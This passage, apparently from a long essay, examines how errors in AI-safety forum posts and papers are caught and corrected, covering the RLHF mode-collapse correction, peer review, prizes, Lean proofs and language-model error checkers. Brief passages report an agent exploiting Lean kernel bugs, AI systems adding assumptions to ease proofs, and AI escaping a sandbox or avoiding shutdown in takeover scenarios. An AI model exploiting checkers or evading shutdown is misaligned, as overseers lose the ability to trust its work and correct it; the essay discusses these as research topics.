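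The notice also appears on at least one other copy. The version of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) on Conjecture's website opens with it, although the page is dated 8 November, before the correction.

The separate post reached far fewer people who went on to write about the subject. LessWrong lists 51 forum pages that link to the original and only four that link to the separate post. Of the 51, 46 appeared after the correction, the latest in March 2026. This does not mean that 46 writers repeated the error, since anyone who follows a link to the original arrives at the notice. The link counts show that this notice mattered much more than the separate post.

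### Who repeated the error

Some later essays avoided the error. *Cyborgism* (2023), a popular essay on using language models for alignment research, links to the post but correctly attributes the narrowing of what models can do to "finetuning or RLHF". *AGI in sight* (2023) also names both methods when it argues that they have not worked well. A commenter objected that the essay's links were bad evidence for this claim, but no correction notice could have prevented that objection, because it was about the links' relevance.

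*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is a harder case. It cites the post when discussing models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, using the new title but a web address that still ends in "due-to-rlhf". However, its authors had not missed the correction. They knew about FeedME and argued, perhaps wrongly, that training a model on highly rated answers is probably much the same as reinforcement learning.

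Others had missed it. In one forum discussion, a writer cited Janus's post to show that RLHF changes models in unintuitive ways, and another reader had to explain that it was evidence about supervised fine-tuning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), published four months after the correction, complained that the connection with RLHF "has stuck" and that several later posts assumed it. As late as February 2025, the author of *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (2025) wrote that the facts did not seem to be widely known. (A reply disputed the charge of lying but agreed that OpenAI's documentation was easy to misread and that the company had not done much to clear things up.)

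### Was the general claim wrong too?

The 2023 critique also tested Janus's observations on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Janus had also been struck that text-davinci-002 kept ending one story with the narrator leaving, but plain davinci did this too, in six of ten attempts. So Janus's remark that the observations stood on their own was overstated for at least one of them.

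The critique also contained an error. It first used davinci as the starting point for the two later models, until commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both on code-davinci-002. Its authors changed the comparison and thanked them. Another commenter thought the critique was wrong to measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. According to an anecdote in Janus's post, OpenAI once over-trained a model to produce cheerful text, and every story it wrote ended at a wedding party. Such a model might be uncertain about the next word at each step and still always reach the wedding.

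That model had learned from a reward, so Janus's post did contain some evidence about reinforcement learning. Better evidence has appeared since. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself causes this loss of variety.

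People who missed the correction therefore hold a general belief that is probably true, but for a false reason. That reason can still mislead them. Someone who thinks RLHF made text-davinci-002 repetitive may expect supervised fine-tuning to avoid the problem, but this model is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can cause it.

### Dates from eight disputes

The table puts this case beside seven others. The third column gives the date of the specific public criticism that the record preserves.

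| Claim | Published | Criticised | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles and female larvae | 2007 | January 2024 | Left the sentence unchanged |
| Half-silvered mirror | 2008 | 2012 (the *i*), 2023 (the missing 1/√2) | Editors added a note about the *i* |
| Proteins and static cling | About 2008 | December 2023 | Mostly reinterpreted it, retired one sentence |
| Coherence theorems | 2017 | 2023 | Defended the claim |
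| Wires as rows of tiles | 2022 | By April 2023 | Conceded some wording, kept the model |
| Mode collapse due to RLHF | November 2022 | November 2022 | Notice, new title, separate post |
| *AI 2027* timelines | April 2025 | June 2025 | Fixed several faults, later built a new model |
| Redundancy theorem | August 2025 | October 2025 | Agreed within days, proved a new theorem |

Critics took between four and sixteen years to catch the errors in the first four rows, and less than a year and a half for the rest. This doesn't show that readers have become quicker, because the table can't yet include recent errors that will take many years to catch. An error from 2025, for example, can't yet have gone unnoticed for fifteen years. The sample is also small and consists of disputes that became well known. Some errors may have been caught earlier than the table shows, since a commenter mentioned the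 mirror's missing factor more than ten years before titotal's critique.

Karma is weak evidence of how many readers each side reached. Yudkowsky's essays from 2007 and 2008 are older than LessWrong, so their scores there cannot reflect their first readers, and *AI 2027* appeared on its own website. In the protein dispute, karma can be compared between two critics. In May 2025, GreaterWrong's list of chemistry posts showed bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* with 182 points, about four times as many as titotal's article, published five days before it. Part of the gap may be because bhauth's post could be read in full on LessWrong, while titotal's was only a link to another site. Differences in tone and content may also have contributed.

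### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Science has much better records of what happens after a correction. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that the results are unreliable, and databases such as PubMed mark the paper as retracted. Researchers can then count how often people still cite it.

Researchers often cite papers that have been retracted. *Supplementary Table 7. Citations of retracted papers* collects average citation counts from earlier studies. In five sets of figures that allow the comparison, between 27% and 53% of a retracted paper's citations came after the retraction. The share varies partly because papers that journals retract quickly have had little time to gather citations beforehand.

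Jodi Schneider, a professor of information sciences, and a colleague examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. In *Continued Use of Retracted Publications*, Wang, Mccullough and Su (2022) looked at 77 retracted articles that experts had recommended in a literature database, and also found that most of the continued use didn't mention the retraction. They want journals to make retraction notices free to read, since a researcher who can't open the notice may never learn what was wrong.

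Many of these citations are more than passing references. In a case study of one retracted paper on respiratory medicine, Schneider found that more than 41% of the later citations that didn't mention the retraction described the paper in detail, according to Lab Manager. Schneider takes such detail as a sign that the citing authors are using the paper to support their own arguments.

Publicity does not solve the problem either. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a widely reported COVID-19 study in June 2020. By the following spring, hundreds of peer-reviewed papers had cited it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hundreds of peer-reviewed papers have cited a retracted study on COVID-19*. Some will have cited it before the retraction or as a warning.

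A forum author can reach readers with a correction more easily than a journal can. A link to a forum post opens the current version, with any notice the author has added, while the copies of papers that researchers have downloaded never change. The author can also add the notice within minutes, without waiting for an editor to investigate.

However, no index records that a forum post has been corrected, so software can't warn a writer who is about to cite it from memory. Calculating an equivalent of the 5.4% figure would require reading every page that mentions the post, including those that don't link to it. We shouldn't apply the figure itself to forums, because journals retract whole papers, often for fraud, whereas a forum correction usually concerns one claim, and people may have good reasons to cite the rest.

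### Readers who have seen the correction

Even people who read a correction may keep relying on the original error. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less often when the later report also pointed to another cause, such as arson.

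Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. They found that people who had read a false claim and its correction still believed the claim more than people who had read neither, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. At the lower figure, the average person in the first group would believe the claim more strongly than about 77% of the second. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations, which would reduce the 77% to 54%. The two analyses included different experiments, so the effect for a technical claim on a forum could be large or barely noticeable.

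Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or when people have heard the claim many times. An author's quick correction of their own post, like Janus's, should therefore work better than a critic's comment under a fifteen-year-old essay, which comes from someone else, years late, and after readers have heard the claim many times.

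The warehouse experiment also suggests that a correction should replace the wrong explanation with the right one. Janus could not do this in November 2022 because OpenAI had not yet described the method. A commenter soon identified it as FeedME, but under the separate post, which only four pages link to. The method is still a "mystery method" in the notice on the original.

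## Reviews, prizes and invitations to object

In most of the disputes so far, one reader happened to look closely and found the error, often years later. Forum organisers, funders and authors have tried to make this checking routine by scheduling reviews, paying for criticism and asking for objections. Hardly anyone has measured whether these practices catch more errors, so the evidence comes mostly from what the reviews contain and who took part.

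### A yearly vote on older posts

Once a year, LessWrong members reassess posts that are one to two years old. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* describes the obvious purpose as making a list of the best ones. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the round for posts from 2024, a member of the site's team adds that few of the forum's subjects allow a decisive experiment, so somebody has to check whether the posts that excited people still make sense once the novelty has worn off.

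A post needs two positive votes to reach a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A voter can give the top score to at most eleven posts.

LessWrong had about 4,250 posts to consider in 2021. Members nominated 452 of them, and 149 (3.5% of the total) received at least one review, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. A review can be a few sentences about how the post helped someone.

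A commenter under the announcement objected that the process makes no attempt to falsify anything, and compared it to the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Most turn over the vowel, but many forget the odd number, which could also break the rule. The commenter wanted an "anti-review" of posts that were popular and turned out to be false. Someone replied that comparing posts' original karma with their review results would produce such a list. But this would also pick out true posts that have become less useful, and would miss false ones that people still rate highly.

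Another commenter pointed out that a post's first review qualifies it for the final vote even if the review is hostile, so someone who thinks the post is wrong may do better not to review it. The commenter suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it would not count towards qualification.

The review is better at getting criticism to readers. If a critical review earns at least 10 karma, LessWrong shows it whenever the site features the post. One of the leading posts in an earlier round was about AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers. John Wentworth disagreed with it, and people who skim the list of best posts see his objection too, which they might have missed if he had published it as a separate post.

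### Two experiments in peer review

In February 2021, adamShimi announced a trial of in-depth reviews on the Alignment Forum with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, 2021). They hoped to learn what makes a review useful and eventually to write guidelines for an official process.

They began with a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, about what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power and the ideas of 2020. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated a 50% chance that this would be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo described several systems that might be transformative, and argued that anyone who found these examples convincing should raise that estimate above 50% and expect such AI sooner.

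Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021), in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, found the scenarios worrying but wrote that the post's relevance depended on an assumption it never defended, that a trillion times more computing power would be available soon. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect this either. He argued that if a trillion times more would very likely be enough for transformative AI, the probability previously placed on larger amounts should shift to smaller ones, including some that developers will reach soon. One reviewer reread the post and admitted having misread "by" as "at" in its claim that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power.

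A commenter then raised a sharper objection than the review had. Suppose you toss two coins. You score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails, with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin is heads, which rules out a 3. The chances of scoring 1 and 2 are now 50% each, because the second toss doesn't affect the first. Scaling up their original chances would wrongly give 67% and 33%. In the same way, evidence that a trillion times is enough might leave the chance that a thousand times is enough almost unchanged. Kokotajlo accepted that the extra probability need not spread evenly, but still thought his argument should shift most people towards smaller amounts. The commenter agreed that it justified some shift.

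LessWrong's organisers later featured the review in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. Kokotajlo wrote there that he was somewhat dismayed to see it. One of the organisers agreed that the review had described Kokotajlo's argument unfairly, and said that ideally he would have read more of the exchange beneath it. A review can itself spread an error, and readers can easily miss a correction in the comments.

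The trial's second review, by Jérémy Perret, examined a research agenda by Abram Demski on teaching machines norms that nobody can fully state. Demski's main example was language, but the reviewers objected that language has no single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different rules. They also thought a technical section belonged in a separate post. These comments are useful advice about clarity, but neither review exposed a false fact or a wrong calculation.

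In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, members were still debating whether to create a formal review process. Rohin Shah, who had criticised coherence arguments, doubted that reviewers would catch many errors, because they would need to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah conceded this but still expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. He already gave researchers private feedback, and estimated that public feedback would take about ten times the work, because he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard.

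### Publishing the referees' comments

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of Joe Carlsmith's 2021 draft report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to the reviews that their writers agreed to share, often with Carlsmith's replies.

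The report divides the catastrophe into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically (65%). People have strong incentives to build it (80%). Making it safe is much harder than making something that merely looks attractive to use (40%). Some of these systems seek power and do great damage (65%), humanity loses control altogether (40%), and this is an existential catastrophe (95%). The result is

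0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the total from 5% to 12%, so the conclusion is sensitive to fairly small disagreements.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies inline, Nate Soares objected to the structure of the argument as well as the numbers. He thought it might be more natural to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there were five, each with an 80% chance, all five would go right only 33% of the time, so the risk would be 67%. Neither calculation contains an arithmetical error, but Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe while Soares lists conditions for survival. Someone who read only Carlsmith's report might not notice that he had made this choice.

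The reviews did not produce agreement. Soares put the probability above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report. The summary gives no reason for the change, so the change can't be credited to the reviewers.

Published reviews have an advantage over a paragraph thanking anonymous referees because readers can judge both the objections and the replies. But the author's employer chose and commissioned the reviewers, and the published set leaves out at least one specialist, an academic economist who declined to have a review made public in this format.

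### Would a journal do better?

When Mowshowitz called titotal's critique of *AI 2027* its peer review, one reader replied that the point of a journal is to get such criticism before publication, from reviewers chosen by an independent editor. Most readers would never see the critique. They would see pages of supplements and assume the forecasters knew what they were doing. Journal review also doesn't stop anyone from publishing a critique afterwards.

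That is right about timing, but it assumes that the referees would have found the faults. Titotal had rebuilt the model's equations and compared them with the code, which is more than most referees do. Formal review is also inconsistent. In 2021, a leading machine learning conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again. The experiment measured acceptance decisions, so it does not show how many errors the referees caught.

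Researchers have since founded a journal for the field, *The Alignment Journal*. It announced eight senior editors and two managing editors, including Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith had consulted about the brain. It began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It welcomes counterexamples and "refutations of published results", which many journals are reluctant to print. It also accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong".

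*An Alignment Journal* describes plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who delivered a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600.

One reviewer will also write a public "reviewer abstract" describing a paper's caveats and weaknesses. The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Demski about when an agent would choose to keep using its decision theory, and warned that the paper's theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". A similar note that the coherence theorems assume complete preferences might have saved people years of argument.

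Abstracts of this kind also make more of the reviewers' opinions public. Reviewers often send confidential comments to the editor. PLOS's *5 things we learned about journal peer review in 2021* (2021) describes a study in which slightly more than half of the reviews recommending rejection came with such comments. But if an author and a reviewer cannot agree on the abstract, the author can withdraw the paper along with it, so the most damaging abstracts may never appear.

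The journal would suit the theorem about shared information, and Gillen and Harwood's refutation of it. It is unlikely to take essays on AI's effects on society, and it will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so its referees would never see the remark about proteins and static cling. It also intends each article to stay unchanged, which makes citations reliable but means authors can't correct an article in place as they can a forum post.

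### What the money rewards

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on one of two questions. The first was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost) is to arrive by 2043. The second was, if AGI arrives by 2070, how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Schukraft reported 135 submissions in the results, and six entries shared $225,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

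Quintin Pope's essay on evolution won a prize despite its false statement about genes. The contest sought "novel considerations", which an essay can offer even if it contains a factual error. The prize helped expose the error by prompting Jan Kulveit's reply.

The table compares this contest with other payments.

| Scheme | What earned the money | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Worldviews Contest | An essay that might change the funder's views | $225,000 among six entries |
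| Brain-efficiency prize | Serious engagement with the physics, right or wrong | $150 to each of four people |
| *AI 2027* bounty | Criticism of the forecast | $500 to each of two critics |
| LessWrong review prizes | An informative review of an older post | Usually $50 to $100 |
| ODYSSEY conference | A useful review, with more for an excellent one | $200 or $400 |
| ERROR | A check of a published paper, with more for serious errors | Up to 1,000 Swiss francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 |

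ERROR, which researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, is the only scheme in the table whose payment rises with the seriousness of the errors. Software companies use similar bounties to find security flaws. The programme set out to check about 100 influential papers over four years, mainly in psychology and related fields. Reviewers need the data and code behind each paper, so ERROR also pays the paper's authors a few hundred francs for taking part, and more if the reviewer finds nothing serious. A bonus for serious errors gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, so someone else has to judge how serious each error is. None of the forum prizes had a judge who could do this for errors in physics.

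The smaller prizes have mixed results. When LessWrong's organiser published *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the site had awarded $4,425 in prizes, none above $200. One reader, a student without a job, commented that $100 for a couple of hours' work was "a pretty big deal". But the money does not necessarily go to critics. In the first round of prizes for reviews of 2022's posts, three of the four top awards went to authors reviewing their own work. Authors can acknowledge errors in such reviews, but an author who missed an error once may well miss it again.

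The EA Forum ended its prize for good posts after three years. In *EA Forum Prize winners for May-July 2021*, the organisers wrote that the prize's impact was hard to determine and that it did not seem to be a strong incentive for most authors. The prize was for writing posts rather than checking them, but this is one of the few cases where anyone looked for an effect.

### Telling readers where to aim

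Authors can also make criticism easier with very little effort. When Shimi asked for posts to review, Wentworth offered five of his own and summed up the claim of each in a sentence, followed by "Come at me bro". He didn't want attacks to be the normal response to a post, because people also need to discuss half-finished ideas. But a confident author should be able to ask readers to attack a claim, and readers should trust the claim more if it survives. An invitation doesn't guarantee a review, however. The trial's first two reviews covered other people's posts, so they didn't test Wentworth's claims.

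At the top of *Links For February 2026*, a collection on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that commenters usually find two or three of the links in each such post to be wrong or misleading. He promises to correct these as he sees them and to highlight important corrections later. Readers can use this error rate to judge how far to trust an unchecked link, though not to identify which links are doubtful. Stating it in advance also makes it less embarrassing for everyone when someone finds a mistake.

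Another habit is to name your cruxes, the claims that would change your mind if they proved false. Critics then know before the debate starts which claims your conclusion depends on. In 2026, David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, released an early prototype that collects such statements from forum posts. None of these habits has a measured effect on how many errors readers find.

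An author can also avoid committing to anything. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, Yudkowsky said that his long reply to Cotra's forecast had amounted to "You don't know, I don't know", and that under pressure he had added that her dates were too late. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had pushed back strongly against late dates but hardly at all against early ones, so readers would infer a forecast that he had never stated and could disown if it failed. Yudkowsky's defence was that rejecting a bad method does not oblige anyone to offer a number. That is true of a single criticism, but the commenter was describing a pattern over several years.

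The same discussion showed how a correction can be missed when a critic stays silent. Yudkowsky had disliked the title *AI 2027* because he thought it would damage credibility once 2027 came, but he hadn't said so because he expected it to have no effect. A team member replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before the launch. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part.

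In 2017, Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, because nobody could collect after extinction, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survived. Accepting these terms doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought extinction was likely, because he also has the use of $100 for thirteen years. If *p* is the chance of extinction, he expects to repay 200(1 − *p*) dollars. With no return on the $100, he would break even at a *p* of 50%. If he could invest it at 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $189, and he would break even at a *p* of only about 6%.

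LessWrong also lets people bet on which posts will do well in its annual review. These markets settle within a couple of years, but they reward people for predicting what voters will like, so someone can win by betting on a false post.

### Opponents who argue for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a test of whether organised argument changes minds about AI risk. It ran from June to October 2022, according to Open Philanthropy. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and they had incentives to persuade each other. Months of debate did little to narrow the gaps between the two groups. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

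In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over about two months, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 170 times higher, down from 250 times at the start. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the discussions caused even this small change.

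The participants also looked for questions whose answers would soon reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI before 2030 that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected even this answer to resolve only a small part of their disagreement. Most of it concerned slower developments and how far to trust long chains of argument, so neither side could refute the other with a fact or a calculation.

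Shah had a similar experience without the formal rules. He guessed that he had spent about six months debating the field's basic disagreements, and thought the main difficulty was finding an approach that would make progress. Another participant in that discussion recalled that a series of long published dialogues between leading researchers had changed many readers' minds, but mostly not those of the researchers themselves.

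## Checking by language models and proof assistants

Software now does some of the checking that used to require a human reader. A proof assistant can verify every step of a mathematical argument, but only after someone has translated the argument into a formal language. Language models can check an essay without that translation, though they miss some errors and raise some mistaken objections.

### Writing the assumption down

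In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If a step is missing, Lean shows what remains to be proved and doesn't accept the proof as complete until the author fills the gap.

Take a sentence that might appear in an essay on coherence: "An agent that doesn't prefer the album to the egg must like the egg at least as much." To formalise it, write *p* ≿ *q* for "the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*", and define "prefers *p* to *q*" as *p* ≿ *q* without *q* ≿ *p*. The agent can then fail to prefer the album in two ways. If egg ≿ album, the claim is true. But album ≿ egg may simply be false, and then the proof is stuck, because nothing yet says that egg ≿ album. The author can finish only by adding an assumption:

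for all *p* and *q*, *p* ≿ *q* or *q* ≿ *p*.

A proof-assistant file for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states the completeness assumption, which essays on coherence theorems had left out for years. Anyone who opens the file can see the assumption and ask whether an AI would satisfy it. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalised the whole theorem in a proof assistant, with AI alignment as one intended application.

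Li's version also contains a mistake that Lean could not catch. The usual continuity axiom says that if an agent prefers lottery *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is better than *q* and another is worse. Li's axiom draws the same conclusion when *p* is only at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, with *p* better than *r*. This allows *p* and *q* to be the same thing. If both are a car and *r* is a bicycle, some gamble between the car and the bicycle has to be better than getting the car for certain. But by the independence axiom, every such gamble is worse than the car. Only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, so the theorem applies only to them.

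Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the axioms. Li could have found the problem by trying to prove in Lean that at least one agent with ordinary preferences satisfies every axiom. Requiring strict preferences would fix it.

### What the certificate leaves out

A proof assistant's kernel can itself have bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), AI testing found several in Lean in 2026, and an OpenAI agent used one to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the bugs. A second, independently written checker is a further safeguard, and Lean's timeline for 2026 includes the launch of a public benchmark for such checkers.

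A more common problem is that the computer has checked only part of an argument. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models human oversight of AI, has seventeen theorems verified in Lean. They cover the part of the model that deals with order, or which quantities are larger than others. The paper says that Lean has not checked its inequalities from real analysis, but a reader who hears only that the results are "machine-checked" would not know this.

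Lean can't check whether a proof's assumptions are true of the world. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down and putting the shutdown button outside an inner sandbox. An AI capable enough to escape would press the button, which would warn its makers before they built anything more dangerous. The paper turns this into an informal theorem, which assumes that the makers have anticipated every dangerous capability, that AI abilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI presses the button, and that people then stop building stronger systems. The proof is one sentence long, and Lean could probably verify a formal version easily, but that wouldn't show whether a company would stop.

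In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that arguments and theorems suggesting AI will be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support concerns about existential risk.

### A theorem recovered with language models

The resampling theorem that Gillen and Harwood refuted in 2025 had been a step towards a larger result. In 2026 Lorell announced in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* that the larger result was true, after spending about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean.

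The theorem concerns two observable quantities, X and Y, and a possibly random variable V that captures what they share. Its error is

*E*(V) = *I*(X;Y|V) + *I*(V;X|Y) + *I*(V;Y|X),

where *I*(A;B|C) is the information that A and B still give about each other once you know C. The first term is zero if V accounts for everything X and Y have in common. The other two are zero if you can learn just as much about V from either observable as from both. According to the theorem, there is always a variable V′ that X and Y fully determine, with *E*(V′) at most a constant times *E*(V). The first proof gave a constant of 1,771. The failed argument had given 9.

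Lorell had not studied the proof closely and described it as "not suitable for even impolite human company". A reader worried that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another reader, who had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier, had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI. This reader connected Lorell's proof to that version and ran the result through a stricter checker, and so did not have to trust any AI's work.

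A reader later used GPT 5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, and looked over the formal statements and was happy with them. After someone asked how the new bound measured error, the reader noticed that it assumed the wrong condition: that you can recover the shared variable from all but one of the observables together, when the reader had meant from any single one. These conditions are the same with two observables, so the original theorem could not have revealed the difference. The reader later proved both versions.

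Others used models to reduce the constant to 698, then 96, and finally below 7, all verified in Lean. Numerical tests had suggested to Lorell that the true value was about 1.838. Readers kept finding distributions that needed a larger constant, and an exact computer calculation eventually showed that the true value is above 2.

A language model also refuted a stronger conjecture in the comments. One reader had proposed that a determined variable could match V on the first term of the error while keeping the other two terms under control. Another reader, who found the subject "above my head", posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y an unreliable report of it. V reveals the toss one time in a hundred and otherwise gives no information about it, so it accounts for 1% of the shared information. A fully determined variable can't reveal the toss only occasionally.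 If it does as well as V on the first term, its other two terms must be at least as large in total as if it revealed the toss every time, so they add up to at least a hundred times V's. As V reveals the toss less often, the ratio grows without limit. The reader who had proposed the conjecture agreed that it was false.

### Searching papers for mistakes

Most essays contain no theorem to formalise, but a language model can still recompute their figures. In 2024, a paper on toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchenware gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, and many people threw away their spatulas. Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project in response, to test how many such errors models can find. The project recruits specialists to check what the models report. It had analysed about 500 papers when heise online's *No more calculation errors?* described it.

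The project's early figures on false alarms were rough. ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025) quotes a *Nature* report that the project's system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. According to the same report, a similar project, YesNoError, had measured false alarms on only about 100 mathematical errors. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that some researchers feared false accusations would damage reputations.

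*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged. Even the best model did badly on it. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) applied a checker based on GPT-5 to 2,500 published AI papers. One instance of the model looked for mistakes and a second tried to filter out false alarms. The researchers themselves then checked every flag in 60 of the papers. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers to see how many the checker missed.

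One of the errors the checker found was in a theorem that a neural network for summarising graphs always gives different graphs different summaries. The checker flagged that the summary pools its numbers without recording which node each came from, and a human reviewer turned this into a counterexample. One graph has nodes numbered 0 and 2, which the network changes to 1 and 3. Another has nodes numbered 1 and 3, which it changes to 0 and 2. The network pools the old and new numbers, so both summaries contain 0, 1, 2 and 3.

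The checker could also compare a claim with its source. It flagged a paper that described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. It had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training data. A reader checking an essay can give the model the cited paper, which might have exposed the sentence about female beetle larvae much sooner. By August 2026, such checks were finding errors in decades-old papers and in reference databases, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026).

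The abstract of *To Err Is Human* overstates the share of identified mistakes for which the checker proposed correct fixes. It gives 75.8%, which is the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157 of 207). The sample contained 240 mistakes, so the correct figure is 65%.

### How well the newer systems do

Three studies from 2026 tested stronger models. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, by Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, describes a system that divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the harder ones and then combines the reports. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues gave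 models two nearly identical plans for an experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder.

| Study | Test | Real errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged errors in 83 papers | 21% | 94% of flags matched no known error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted errors; 316 flags in 60 published papers | 60% of planted errors | 17% of flags |
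| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs | 55% with one call to a model, 90% with the full system | No figure |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors in 24 papers | 72% for the best model, 83% for six combined | No figure |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 pairs of plans, each shown in both orders | Opus 5 right both times in 78% of pairs (chance is 25%) | Does not apply |

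Models have clearly improved, but by less than the rise from 21% to 90% suggests. The 21% figure includes duplicated images, which the best model of 2025 never caught. Given four attempts, that model found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram's team also used a more lenient grader. The false alarm rate of 17% is low, but it comes from papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious.

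Small errors in formulas are still hard to find. In Nguyen's test, the best system caught 83% of false claims but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. Yudkowsky's missing factor of 1/√2 was an error of this kind.

### Agreeing with the author and objecting to nothing

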